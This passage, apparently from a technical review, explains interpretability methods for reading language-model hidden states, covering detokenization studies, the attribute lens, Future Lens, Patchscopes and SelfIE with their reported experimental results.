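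Next, they split words that are normally a single token into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and applied a version of the logit lens at the last piece. This version compared the hidden state with the input embeddings to identify the current word rather than the next one. At layer 15, the original word ranked first for more than 80% of the split words.

This test only works for words that have a vector in the vocabulary. For other words, Kaplan and colleagues used patching. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the vector for X with the hidden state of the word's last piece. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it did not do so with a state from any layer.

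Feucht and colleagues found that a word's pieces disappear from the early layers of Llama-2-7b, yet Kaplan and colleagues got the same model to write the pieces out from states at about the same depth. The likely explanation is that the state identifies the word as a whole, and the model then spells it. A linear probe that looks for "un" and "h" finds little, although the model can still write "unhappiness". Feucht and colleagues mention earlier work that found neurons in late layers that seem to do this kind of spelling, for example by promoting "rag" after "st" to produce "straggler".

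The model also seems to use these whole-word representations. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names into two pieces and asked for the capitals, Llama2-7B answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the few feedforward updates that carried the country's name, but only to 74% when they removed the same number of random updates.

### Later tests of detokenization

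In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how twelve models from eight families combine the pieces of a split word. They ran Llama 2 7B on "poor", split into "po" and "or", and on "error", split into "err" and "or". They then patched the output of one early attention step at "or" from the first run into the second. Near the top of the model, the hidden state in the second run resembled the one for "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful combinations. In the twelve models, most of this combining happened in the first 6 to 30% of the layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) also studied this process, using a model's weights alone.

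Detokenization sometimes fails. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as for the unsplit word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating "d" as the start of a new word. Their method compares each split word with its single-token version, so it leaves out words that always take several tokens, which cause the most trouble for a lens.

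Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write a whole name from a single hidden state. They took the hidden state at the last token of a name in a news text and trained one extra vector per layer to prompt the model to write the name. Most of the names had two or more tokens, and the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When they trained the same kind of vector on random three-token sequences, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced only 9%. The model therefore handles names differently from random sequences, rather than simply keeping a copy of the last few tokens.

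The hidden state of a name's last token often doesn't hold the full name. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of the names from that hidden state alone and 93% when the original text was also in its context. Morand and colleagues suggest that a model has little need to store a name in one place when attention can retrieve it from the context. Frequent names were easier to recover than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. The 64% is a conservative estimate because writing "New York City" for a state taken from "NYC" counted as an error.

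These studies reach different conclusions about how complete the process is, but together they provide good evidence that many hidden states represent words and names that have no row in W_U.

### What a hidden state predicts and what it contains

A hidden state can also contain information that the model won't write next, such as Miles Davis's nationality at the token "Davis". Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work showing that facts about the Space Needle are concentrated at the last token of its name, "le", even though the next word is more likely to be "is" or "in" than "Seattle".

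In one example from *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) take the hidden state at "States" from a text that mentions the United States and patch it into a second prompt, "The largest city in x", in place of x. If the model continues with "New York City", the hidden state was enough for the model to recover the country's largest city, whatever token came next in the original text.

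The claim that the state "contains" the largest city could mean that the vector at "States" already encodes New York City, or only that it identifies the country and the second run looks up the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the state stored it. But the second run can't copy the answer from the original text, because the patch cuts the state off from that text. A lens misses the largest city under either meaning, since neither makes "New York City" a likely next phrase.

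The choice of layer also matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that attributes were harder to extract from later layers than a probe's results would suggest, and they think this is because those layers shift towards predicting the next token. Kaplan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the original word became harder to recover from split words after the middle layers. If this is right, attributes are least accessible in the layers where a lens is most accurate.

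One could train a separate map for each attribute, such as capitals or currencies, roughly as the attribute lens, a 2023 method, does. But someone has to choose the attributes in advance, as with a probe.

### Who bit whom?

Relations are difficult for a lens to express, even when every word involved has its own token and appears in the output. Suppose a lens ranks "dog", "bites" and "man" highest after both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The same tokens appear in both outputs, although the two sentences describe different events.

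The list is ordered only by score. "Dog" may rank above "man" because the dog is the biter, because the word came more recently, or because the text is about pets. Nothing in the lens's training or formula links rank to grammatical role. To distinguish the roles, the output would need separate scores for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten", but W_U has only one row for "dog". The list also can't show the same token twice, so it can't represent "dog bites dog". If "not" appears in the list, a reader can't tell what it negates.

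A sentence marks these roles with word order or grammatical endings, so generated text can express the difference if the hidden state contains it. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) come fairly close to testing whether it does in *SelfIE*, where they had a model describe its own hidden states. They used passages from text-based games in which characters' actions change the state of objects. They took the hidden state at the last mention of an object and had LLaMA-2-70B-Chat choose between a true and a false description of the object's condition. It chose correctly about 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the hidden state at an object's name can carry the object's condition as well as its identity. It's weaker evidence about roles, because attaching "open" to a box is simpler than recording which of two animals did what to the other.

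### What a lens can still show

Chen and colleagues object that earlier lenses fail on complex concepts because they explain a hidden state with only one or a few tokens. That describes the output fairly, but a few tokens can convey quite a lot. A single token can name something larger, as "jazz" names a whole tradition of music. In Kaplan and colleagues' split-word test, one vocabulary entry correctly identified a word that the model had received in two to five pieces. Several tokens together can also suggest a concept that none of them names. If "Manhattan", "Brooklyn" and "subway" top the list, most readers will think of New York City.

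A suitable prompt can let a single token express a relation. If the text reads "A dog bites a man. The one who was bitten is the", the next token is "man", and a lens can show at which layer that answer appears. One token is enough because the prompt has already specified the role. This only works at a position where the model is answering the question, and someone has to think of the question first.

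The full list also contains more information than its top entries show. GPT-2's W_U has far more rows than a hidden state has entries, so one could almost certainly solve for the normalised hidden state from the exact scores. The logit lens therefore destroys almost no information, and a computer could recover an attribute from the full set of scores whenever it could recover it from the vector itself. Information is lost when a person reads only the top ten tokens, or when a trained lens maps different states to the same prediction, as perfect per-position predictors would do with "New York" and "New Diego".

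Missing words are the easiest of these problems to fix, because one can add rows to W_U. Kaplan and colleagues built new vocabulary entries for multi-token words from the model's own hidden states, then adjusted them in a short training run. On Arabic Wikipedia, Llama2-7B predicted the new whole-word tokens correctly 40.2% of the time, while the original model predicted the first pieces of those words correctly 41.3% of the time. On English Wikipedia, the figures were 17.1% and 32.2%. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) builds on this method to choose which words to add. With such a vocabulary, a lens could print "unhappiness" as one entry. But it isn't feasible to add a row for every fact about every country, or for every possible event involving a dog and a man.

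A ranked list of tokens doesn't show how the top tokens relate to each other, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't change that. The softmax makes the token probabilities sum to one, which suits a set of alternatives better than the parts of a single idea. If a lens gives "dog" and "man" 50% each, the hidden state may represent an event that involves both, or it may represent two alternatives for the next word.

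## How did researchers first read more than the next token from one hidden state?

In 2023, two projects tried to read more than the next token from a single hidden state. The attribute lens outputs a chosen attribute of a person or thing in the text, such as the instrument a musician plays, even if the text doesn't go on to mention it. Future Lens outputs the next several tokens.

### A linear map for one relation

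To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a language model has to get from the hidden state at "Davis" to the word "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied how complicated that step is in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. The step starts from s, the hidden state at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and ends at o, the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the layers in between compute o as a function of s, o = F(s). F is highly nonlinear, but it might be nearly linear over the hidden states of musicians, just as a curve can look nearly straight over a short stretch.

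Hernandez and colleagues calculated a linear approximation from the model's own derivatives, without training anything. Suppose that raising one entry of s by 0.01 raises some entry of o by 0.03. The slope between those two entries is then 3, and the Jacobian W is the table of such slopes for every pair of entries. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Its hidden states have 4,096 entries, so W has nearly 17 million. Given a musician whose output is already known, such as the tuba player Carol Jantsch, with hidden state s0, the approximation is

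F(s) ≈ F(s0) + W (s − s0)

The estimate for Miles Davis starts from the output for Jantsch and adjusts it for the difference between the two hidden states. Multiplying out gives W s + b, where b = F(s0) − W s0. Because any one musician might be unusual, Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples. The final map, which they call a linear relational embedding, is

LRE(s) = β W s + b

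The number β corrects for slopes that are too small. For capital cities, the model's output changed about four times as much between two countries as W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues set β to 2.25 for GPT-J, which raised the average agreement between the maps and the model from 43% to 59%. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without this correction, the part of the output that all subjects share dominates, and the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

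The attribute lens applies this map to any hidden state h and passes the result to the model's usual output step:

AttributeLens(h) = LogitLens(LRE(h))

The tuned lens has the same form, but its map is trained to match the next-token prediction, while this map approximates the answer to a question about the subject. Hernandez and colleagues applied such maps to the text "Bill Bradley was a", about an American senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. A map for sports yielded basketball, and a map for universities yielded Princeton.

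### Which relations the maps fit

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, using only facts that the model completed correctly. They measured a map's faithfulness, which is how often its top token matches the model's top token on new subjects. They found a robust map, roughly one with faithfulness above 60%, for 48% of the relations. The table gives some results for GPT-J.

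| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation → typical gender | 2 | 98% |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Country → capital city | 24 | 88% |
| Person → university | 69 | 64% |
| Person → instrument | 6 | 59% |
| Person → father | 968 | 7% |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 6% |

The 98% for gender is weaker evidence than the score for past tenses, because a random guess between two answers would be right half the time. The score for universities is probably too high, because faithfulness compares only the first token of each answer, and the 69 universities have just 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues had the same problem with OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, which answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match many of those answers without any information about where a person studied. The attribute lens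 therefore doesn't solve the problem of reading names that take several tokens.

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure across several layers. If so, a linear readout can miss facts that the model can retrieve.

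Where a map does fit, there is also evidence that the model uses the directions the map identifies. Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to calculate how the hidden state for Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to become "guitar". When they made that change during a run, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Edits like this succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations, though the researchers had chosen the layer and other settings for each relation to maximise this score.

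Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals down to 7.5% for fathers, and asked whether they could predict it without using the relations. They built a related lens from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filling the gap with names of countries, people and other subjects, and measured how high the lens ranked the model's answer for each relation. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the maps. A relation seems to be linearly decodable mainly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. The number of possible answers also matters. Relations with few possible answers tended to do better than the score predicted, while fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have many, did worse.

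### Why each relation needs its own map

The hidden state at "Davis" is the same vector whether someone wants to know what Miles Davis played or where he was born. A fixed map gives one output for each input, so it can't return "trumpet" for one question and "Alton", his birthplace in Illinois, for the other. The words "plays the" tell the model which attribute to output, but in the attribute lens W and b must specify the attribute, so someone has to choose the relation, find examples of it and calculate a new map for each relation.

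However, maps for different relations can overlap. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that some worked surprisingly well, with faithfulness above 70% in several cases. For example, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a character trait overlapped. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as gender or country. They also represented all 47 relations with fewer than a million shared parameters instead of about 788 million, with no significant loss of accuracy. But the shared version worked on new relations only if they were close in meaning to ones it had already learned, so a question unlike those still needs new examples.

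The attribute lens can find information about its chosen relation that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that each stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the attribute lens to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71%.

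Some of the lookup may happen after the hidden state, as in the example of the largest city in the United States, because W comes from the model's later layers. But Hernandez and colleagues found that maps built on the subject's raw embedding were much less faithful, so the early layers must add something to the name that makes its attributes easier for a linear map to extract.

The maps also support the idea that later layers drop information about the subject in favour of the next token. For the sports that athletes play, faithfulness was high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then fell sharply. When Hernandez and colleagues removed "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that the sport was the next token after the athlete's name, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

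### Three ways to find "York"

Pal and colleagues took hidden states from ordinary text, without choosing relations in advance, and tried to recover whatever GPT-J would generate next, up to four tokens ahead. In their main example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They asked whether the hidden state at "in", from which the model will predict "New", also contains enough information to recover "York" and "City".

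Pal and colleagues first tried two kinds of linear predictor. The first takes the hidden state at "in" after some layer and estimates the final-layer hidden state one position later, from which the model would predict "York". The model's own output step then turns the estimate into token scores. This is close to the tuned lens, except that the target lies at a later position. The second kind directly predicts the scores for all 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. They trained a separate predictor of each kind for every layer and every distance.

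The next method patches a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The researchers run GPT-J on the sentence about Madison Square Garden and save the hidden state at "in" after, say, layer 14. They then run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about". At the last token, "about", they replace the hidden state after layer 14 with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual. This prompt doesn't mention New York, so if the model writes "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted vector or from what the later layers retrieve with its help. The actual tests used similarly generic prompts, such as "The multi-tokens present here are" followed by an opening quotation mark.

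A generic prompt may be bad at bringing out what a hidden state contains, so Pal and colleagues also trained a soft prompt, ten vectors that take the place of words and don't have to match any real token. Training leaves GPT-J frozen and adjusts only these vectors, so that the patched run gives nearly the same distribution for the token after next as the original run did, measured by KL divergence. Each layer gets its own soft prompt.

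Pal and colleagues took their training and test text from the Pile, the large text collection on which GPT-J was trained. They trained the linear predictors on 100,000 tokens and the soft prompts on 10,000 of those. The test set had 1,000 tokens, preceded by an average of 535 tokens each. They chose only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token.

### What the model's own layers add

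The table gives the percentage of test positions where each method's top token matched GPT-J's, using the best layer for each method and distance. The figures come from the version of the paper by Pal and colleagues.

| Method | Next token ("New") | Token after next ("York") | Third token ("City") | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, predicting scores for tokens | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
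| Linear, predicting a hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant into a generic prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant with a soft prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, got the token after next right 20.1% of the time. The soft prompt was right more than twice as often. It also beat the best linear predictor by 19 percentage points, which is far too large a gap to be chance with 1,000 test positions.

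The soft prompt did better than the linear map with a tenth of the training tokens and far fewer parameters than the map's 4,096 by 4,096 entries. Most of its extra accuracy probably comes from GPT-J's own later layers, which can do nonlinear processing and retrieve facts the model has learned. For instance, the hidden state at "in" might encode "New York City" as one place, which the later layers might then turn into separate words. A linear predictor has to extract "York" from the vector in one step. If this is the explanation, the model can recover information from its own hidden states that a linear readout misses, as the results for CEOs also suggested.

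But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the patched run was given tokens that the linear predictors never saw. To test whether it predicts "York", Pal and colleagues added "New" from the original run to the prompt, and to test for "City", they added "New York". This may explain why the generic prompt became *more* accurate at longer distances, since "City" is an easy guess after "New York" whatever the transplanted vector contains.

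The added tokens can't account for the whole lead, because the generic prompt had them too and was still less accurate than the linear predictors on the token after next, and barely better than the bigram model. But a soft prompt might also improve GPT-J's predictions from the added tokens alone. Running the soft prompt with "New" added but an irrelevant hidden state in place of the one from "in" would test this. The bigram model is only a partial substitute for this control, because GPT-J is much better at continuing text than a table of word pairs.

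The soft prompts worked best on the token after next at layer 14, halfway through the model, while accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. That would fit the drop in faithfulness that Hernandez and colleagues saw after layer 17. However, the method itself causes some of the decline in later layers. Later positions can receive information from a transplanted vector only through attention in the layers above it. The last layer has no layers above it, so a transplant there couldn't help the model predict "York" even if the vector encoded that word.

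Pal and colleagues used the soft prompts to build a tool called Future Lens. It shows a grid like the logit lens's, but each cell contains four tokens. For the text "Marty McFly from", the cells at "from" show places such as Australia and Boston in the early layers, then phrases about a movie, and finally "Back to the Future" near the top. At "Marty", before the model has processed the surname, several cells show "McDonough".

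A user can partly judge when to trust these phrases from GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The soft prompt predicted the token after next correctly 26% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. For names of several tokens, accuracy on the token after next was 44%, slightly below the overall figure, so information about later tokens isn't limited to the whole-name representations that detokenization produces.

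All of these figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary text, because the test positions were ones where the model predicts the next token correctly, and text tends to be more predictable there. Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J, mostly on English, and only up to four tokens ahead. Each layer also needs its own training run, and, as with the tuned lens, the training doesn't reward extracting facts that the model isn't about to write.

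### The order of publication

The logit lens appeared in 2020 and the tuned lens in early 2023. On their project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) list both lenses as work they built on, along with *Jump to Conclusions*, a 2023 paper that used linear maps to skip from an early layer to a later one. The attribute lens followed in August 2023 and Future Lens in November. David Bau of Northeastern University is an author of both, and the Future Lens paper contrasts its use of ordinary text with the fixed relations of the attribute lens.

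Patchscopes and SelfIE, which use patching to have a model describe its hidden states, came out in 2024. Patchscopes resembles Future Lens with more useful prompts in place of the generic one, but it may not have been developed from it, since Ghandeharioun and colleagues call Future Lens "contemporary to our work". They drew more clearly on the attribute lens, using its dataset of relations to build one of their tests. They also acknowledge that patching was not new, and claim only to be the first, as far as they know, to use it for decoding hidden states in a "configurable and expressive manner".

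## How does a model describe its own hidden state in Patchscopes and SelfIE?

Patchscopes came out in January 2024. SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, came out in March and describes Patchscopes as concurrent work. The two methods are very similar, but the researchers developed them for somewhat different reasons.

### Why the researchers wanted descriptions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues were dissatisfied with both probes and lenses. A probe needs preset labels, which are impractical when an attribute has thousands of possible values or when nobody knows the values beforehand. Lenses become much less accurate in early layers, and their output is often hard to interpret. Neither tool can give an explanation in ordinary language. The researchers also call it "myopic" to use patching only to find where a model stores information, which had been its main use.

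Chen and colleagues were instead concerned that a chat model's explanation of its answer may not match how the model arrived at it, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, for example, answered a version of the trolley problem differently when the prompt also asked for a reason. Hidden states are closer to the actual computation, but the existing ways of reading them seemed too limited, because probes cover only a small set of concepts and lenses explain a hidden state with "one or few tokens". They also wanted to use descriptions of hidden states to control models, by editing a layer until its output gets a different description.

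Both papers therefore complain that lenses say too little, but only the Patchscopes paper mentions early layers. Their choice of baselines differs too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compare their method with the logit lens and the tuned lens at predicting the next token, and with probes at extracting attributes. Chen and colleagues compare their descriptions only with probes. The limits of the lenses seem to have been about as important as the limits of probes for Patchscopes, and a lesser concern for SelfIE. (Introductions to papers tend to list the faults that the new method fixes, so they are imperfect evidence of what prompted the work.)

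Improvements in language models also motivated both groups, largely apart from any problem with the lenses. Models had become good at summarising text and answering questions, so researchers could use that ability to read hidden states instead of training a new decoder.

### The parts of a Patchscope

The tuple (S, i, M, l) identifies the hidden state that a researcher wants to read, where S is the source prompt, i is a position in that prompt, M is the model that processes it, and l is the layer. A second tuple, (T, i*, f, M*, l*), defines what happens to that hidden state. T is the target prompt, i* is the position of its placeholder, and f is a function applied to the hidden state before it enters the target model M* at layer l*. Each choice of the second tuple is one Patchscope.

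Write h(i, l) for the source hidden state and h*(i*, l*) for the one at the placeholder. The patch is then

h*(i*, l*) ← f(h(i, l))

where the arrow means that the vector on the right replaces the one on the left while the target model is running. In the simplest case, M* is the same model as M, and f is the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the source prompt "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars", which they use to test whether the model has identified who "CEO" refers to.

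1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state at "CEO" after layer l.
2. Apply f to the saved vector. Here f is the identity, so nothing changes.
3. Run the model on the target prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" as far as layer l*.
4. Replace the hidden state at "?" with the saved vector, run the remaining layers, and let the model generate text.

In their example, the model writes "Jeff Bezos". His name appears in neither prompt, so the model must have connected "Amazon", "former" and "CEO" with what it learned in training. At least in the later layers, a lens on the same vector would more likely show words that can follow "CEO", such as verbs.

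### How the target prompt sets the question

The prompt about cats works because language models tend to continue patterns. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain in a blog post, each example is a word, an arrow and the same word again. With any other word in place of the question mark, the model should repeat that word. Patching replaces the question mark with a hidden state vector instead, and the model repeats whatever the vector represents, as far as it can, without being trained to interpret hidden states.

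Researchers can ask different questions about the same vector by changing the target prompt. For example, the vector might come from "States" in a text that mentions the United States. The Patchscopes paper uses three main kinds of prompt.

| Target prompt | Question | Target layer | Output that the researchers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens, then a placeholder | Which token does the vector represent? | Same as the source layer | Scores for the next token |
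| "The largest city in x" | What is the largest city there? | Every layer in turn | Up to 20 tokens of text |
| Three names with descriptions, then x | What is this? | Same as the source layer | A short description |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the first of these the token identity prompt. They fill it with randomly chosen tokens and use it to estimate the model's final prediction from an earlier layer. Given the vector at "the" in "Miles Davis plays the", the model should repeat "trumpet" if the vector already encodes that word, or "the" if it still mostly encodes the input token. As with a lens, the output is a distribution over single tokens, and the top token might come from the input or from a prediction. The Jeff Bezos example adds a third possibility, that the top token names what the input token refers to.

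The repeated pairs seem to help. In a test on LLaMA2 13B, the researchers patched the hidden state into a prompt that contained only padding and a single token, with no pattern to continue. This generally worked less well than the token identity prompt, which gave similar results across five random sets of pairs. So the model's remaining layers alone don't explain how well the token identity prompt works.

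The prompt "The largest city in x" contains no examples, only an unfinished phrase. To ask about money, a researcher changes it to "The official currency of x" and patches in the same vector. The wording of the target prompt thus replaces the attribute lens's separate maps. Someone still has to think of the question, and this one presupposes that the vector represents a place.

The entity description prompt is more open. It contains lines such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", a similar line about Samsung, and then a bare x. Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed it for early layers, to follow how a model combines the words of a name. They take the hidden state at the last token of the name and patch it in at x, and the model continues with a description of whatever x now represents.

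Even this prompt influences the answer, because a list of three named things makes the model likely to add a fourth. When the researchers patched in a vector from the end of "Titanic" after the first layer of Pythia 12B, the model continued with "loud" and then described Apple's cloud storage. The vector apparently encoded only the final "c", which the model completed to "cloud", something it could describe.

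The model's answer depends heavily on the prompt, as a demonstration in the slides for Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conference talk shows. They patched one hidden state for "Cape Town", from layer 3 of Vicuna 13B, into three prompts. With "Tell me a story about X", the model produced a story about a girl named Nandi who lived in Cape Town. With "Generally, the weather in X", it described mild winters and warm summers. Given a prompt for the latitude and longitude, it correctly placed the city in South Africa but gave coordinates roughly 600 kilometres too far north.

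The vector carried enough information to identify Cape Town, but the model made up Nandi to satisfy the request for a story. The model most likely produced the coordinates from an inaccurate memory after recognising the city, even though they look like a fact read from the hidden state.

### SelfIE's request for a summary

A chat model can summarize a passage when asked to, without special training. In SelfIE, Chen and colleagues keep the request but replace the passage with a hidden state. The name is short for "self-interpretation of embeddings", where "embedding" means a hidden state from any layer.

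In the standard version, the target prompt has five placeholder tokens where the user's message would normally be, followed by the beginning of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, the saved vector replaces the hidden state at each placeholder. The model then continues the reply one token at a time. The replacement stays in place throughout, so every new token can draw on the vector.

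Without a supplied start to its reply, a chat model might respond to the strange message by asking what the user meant. The wording of that start also determines what the model is asked about the hidden state, as it does in Patchscopes. To find out which object or person a state represents, Chen and colleagues start the reply with a suitable category followed by "mentioned in the message is". For their text-based games, they start it with a promise to choose strictly between two conditions of an object, such as "open" and "closed".

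Generated text has no natural stopping point, so the model can add things that aren't in the vector. Chen and colleagues give the example of a state that the model describes as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may have encoded only the mountain, and the model may have predicted the rest from the words it had already written. They score each word by how much the inserted vector raises its probability, which helps identify the words that came from the vector.

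In Patchscopes notation, SelfIE has M* = M, f as the identity and l* = 3. It differs mainly in replacing the hidden states at several positions at once, while the formal definition of a Patchscope has a single position i*.

| | Patchscopes | SelfIE |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | Examples to continue, or an unfinished phrase | A message to summarise, with the reply already begun |
| Target layer | Usually the source layer, or every layer in turn | Layer 3 |
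| Positions replaced | One, at the end of the prompt | Five, before the start of the reply |
| Models in the main experiments | GPT-J, Pythia, LLaMA2 and Vicuna | LLaMA-2-Chat |

The kind of prompt affects which models can use it. Base models such as GPT-J, without assistant training, can continue a pattern or finish a phrase. SelfIE's request needs a model that follows instructions, which smaller chat models do less reliably. When Chen and colleagues asked models to choose between two conditions, the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat gave some other answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the 70B version. When they did choose, the smaller models were about as accurate as the large one. A bad description can therefore come from a model's difficulty with the task, even when the hidden state contains the right information.

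The position of the placeholder matters too. In the Patchscopes prompts it comes last, so the model predicts the first word of its answer directly from the patched position. In SelfIE, the words "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" separate the placeholder from the answer, so attention has to carry the information across them. Using five copies of the vector probably increases its influence on the answer, and a five-token message may also look more like something to summarise.

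### Which layer should receive the vector?

A vector inserted at the layer it came from is in the right basis, because the layers above normally receive vectors from that depth. When SelfIE inserts a vector from layer 60 at layer 3, layer 4 has to process an input it would never normally receive. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this works because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, which should give all layers a shared representation. That is partly true, but Belrose and colleagues measured drift between distant layers, which is a reason to doubt the explanation.

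Inserting the vector at an early layer leaves more layers in which attention can carry its information to other positions, as with Future Lens. In the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was generally higher when they inserted the vector below layer 20. They suggest that information from a vector inserted too late can't reach the position where the model writes its answer.

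Inserting a hidden state at a late layer also leaves traces of the placeholder. Replacing the hidden state of "x" at layer 30 does not change its hidden states at layers 1 to 29. As the model generates a description, each new token can attend to those earlier states, which still represent an ordinary letter x. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. With states from the name "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described a socialite when the source and target layer was 5 or 6, but by layer 10 it wrote "x is a placeholder". The first token of an answer avoids the problem if the placeholder comes last in the prompt, because the model predicts that token from the patched position, where the inserted vector has replaced the old one.

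Later work tends to favour inserting the hidden state at an early layer for longer descriptions. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) still recommend trying the source layer first as the target, but suggest an earlier target layer for open-ended text. To describe entities, they patch states from all 40 layers of a model into its first layer. They also recommend placing the placeholder late in the prompt, and warn that complicated prompts may require testing many configurations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) inserts vectors in place of the placeholder's token embedding. Its prompt asks what the placeholder means and begins the definition, so it combines the Patchscopes framework with a request much like SelfIE's.

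### Reading one model with another

The target model M* can differ from the model that produced the hidden state. A small model may encode something it can't describe well, and a larger one might describe it better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this by patching states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B.

A hidden state from Vicuna 7B needs conversion before it can be used in Vicuna 13B, because it has 4,096 entries and Vicuna 13B's hidden states have 5,120. Adding 1,024 zeros would make the lengths match, but the entries still wouldn't correspond. The models learned their directions in separate training runs, so there is no reason to expect the direction that represents jazz in one to represent jazz in the other. This is the same problem as in nostalgebraist's hypothetical rotated model, except that here the two bases actually differ.

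Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore learn an affine map, much like the tuned lens's translators:

f(h) = A h + b

For the two Vicuna models, A has 5,120 rows and 4,096 columns, about 21 million entries, and b has 5,120 entries. To learn such a map, one can run both models on the same text, pair their hidden states at the same positions, and adjust A and b until the small model's converted states are close to the large model's states. The researchers trained their maps on 10,000 samples from the Pile.

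Two closely related models may not need a learned map between them. The tuned lens's translators transferred well from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, so fine-tuning probably left the basis mostly unchanged, and the identity function might be good enough between those two. Hussein and colleagues consider it an open question whether any suitable map exists between models from different families, and they expect that it would have to be more complex than an affine one.

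With the learned maps, the larger Vicuna generally described names from the smaller model's hidden states better than the smaller model did itself. But the map requires training data, which Patchscopes otherwise avoids, and its constant b can favour common answers whatever the hidden state, as in the tuned lens. The larger model can also add information of its own. If Vicuna 7B's hidden state merely identifies Diana, Princess of Wales, Vicuna 13B can add details of her life that the smaller model never learned. A fuller description is then better evidence of what the larger model has learned about Diana than of what the smaller one had encoded.

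## In what sense are the lenses special cases of Patchscopes?

A Patchscope inserts a vector into a model's run on a second prompt, called the target run, and the model then generates text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that a lens, which multiplies one vector by a matrix, is the special case in which the vector enters the target run after the last layer.

### Patching after the last layer

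Take the patch h*(i*, l*) ← f(h(i, l)), use the same model for both runs, and set the target layer l* to L, the model's last layer. By that point the target run has finished all its attention and feedforward steps. Only the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax remain, and they process each position separately. At the placeholder, the patched vector has replaced everything that the target run had computed. The distribution for the next token is therefore

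p = softmax(W_U · Norm(f(h(i, l))))

The target prompt T doesn't appear in this formula, so it has no effect on p. The formula is the logit lens if f is the identity, and the tuned lens if f(h) = A h + b.

In the toy model, suppose we save the vector (1, 5, 7) from "Miles Davis plays the" and patch it into a run on a cake recipe, after the last layer. The output step computes the same four scores as before, and "jazz" gets 58%.

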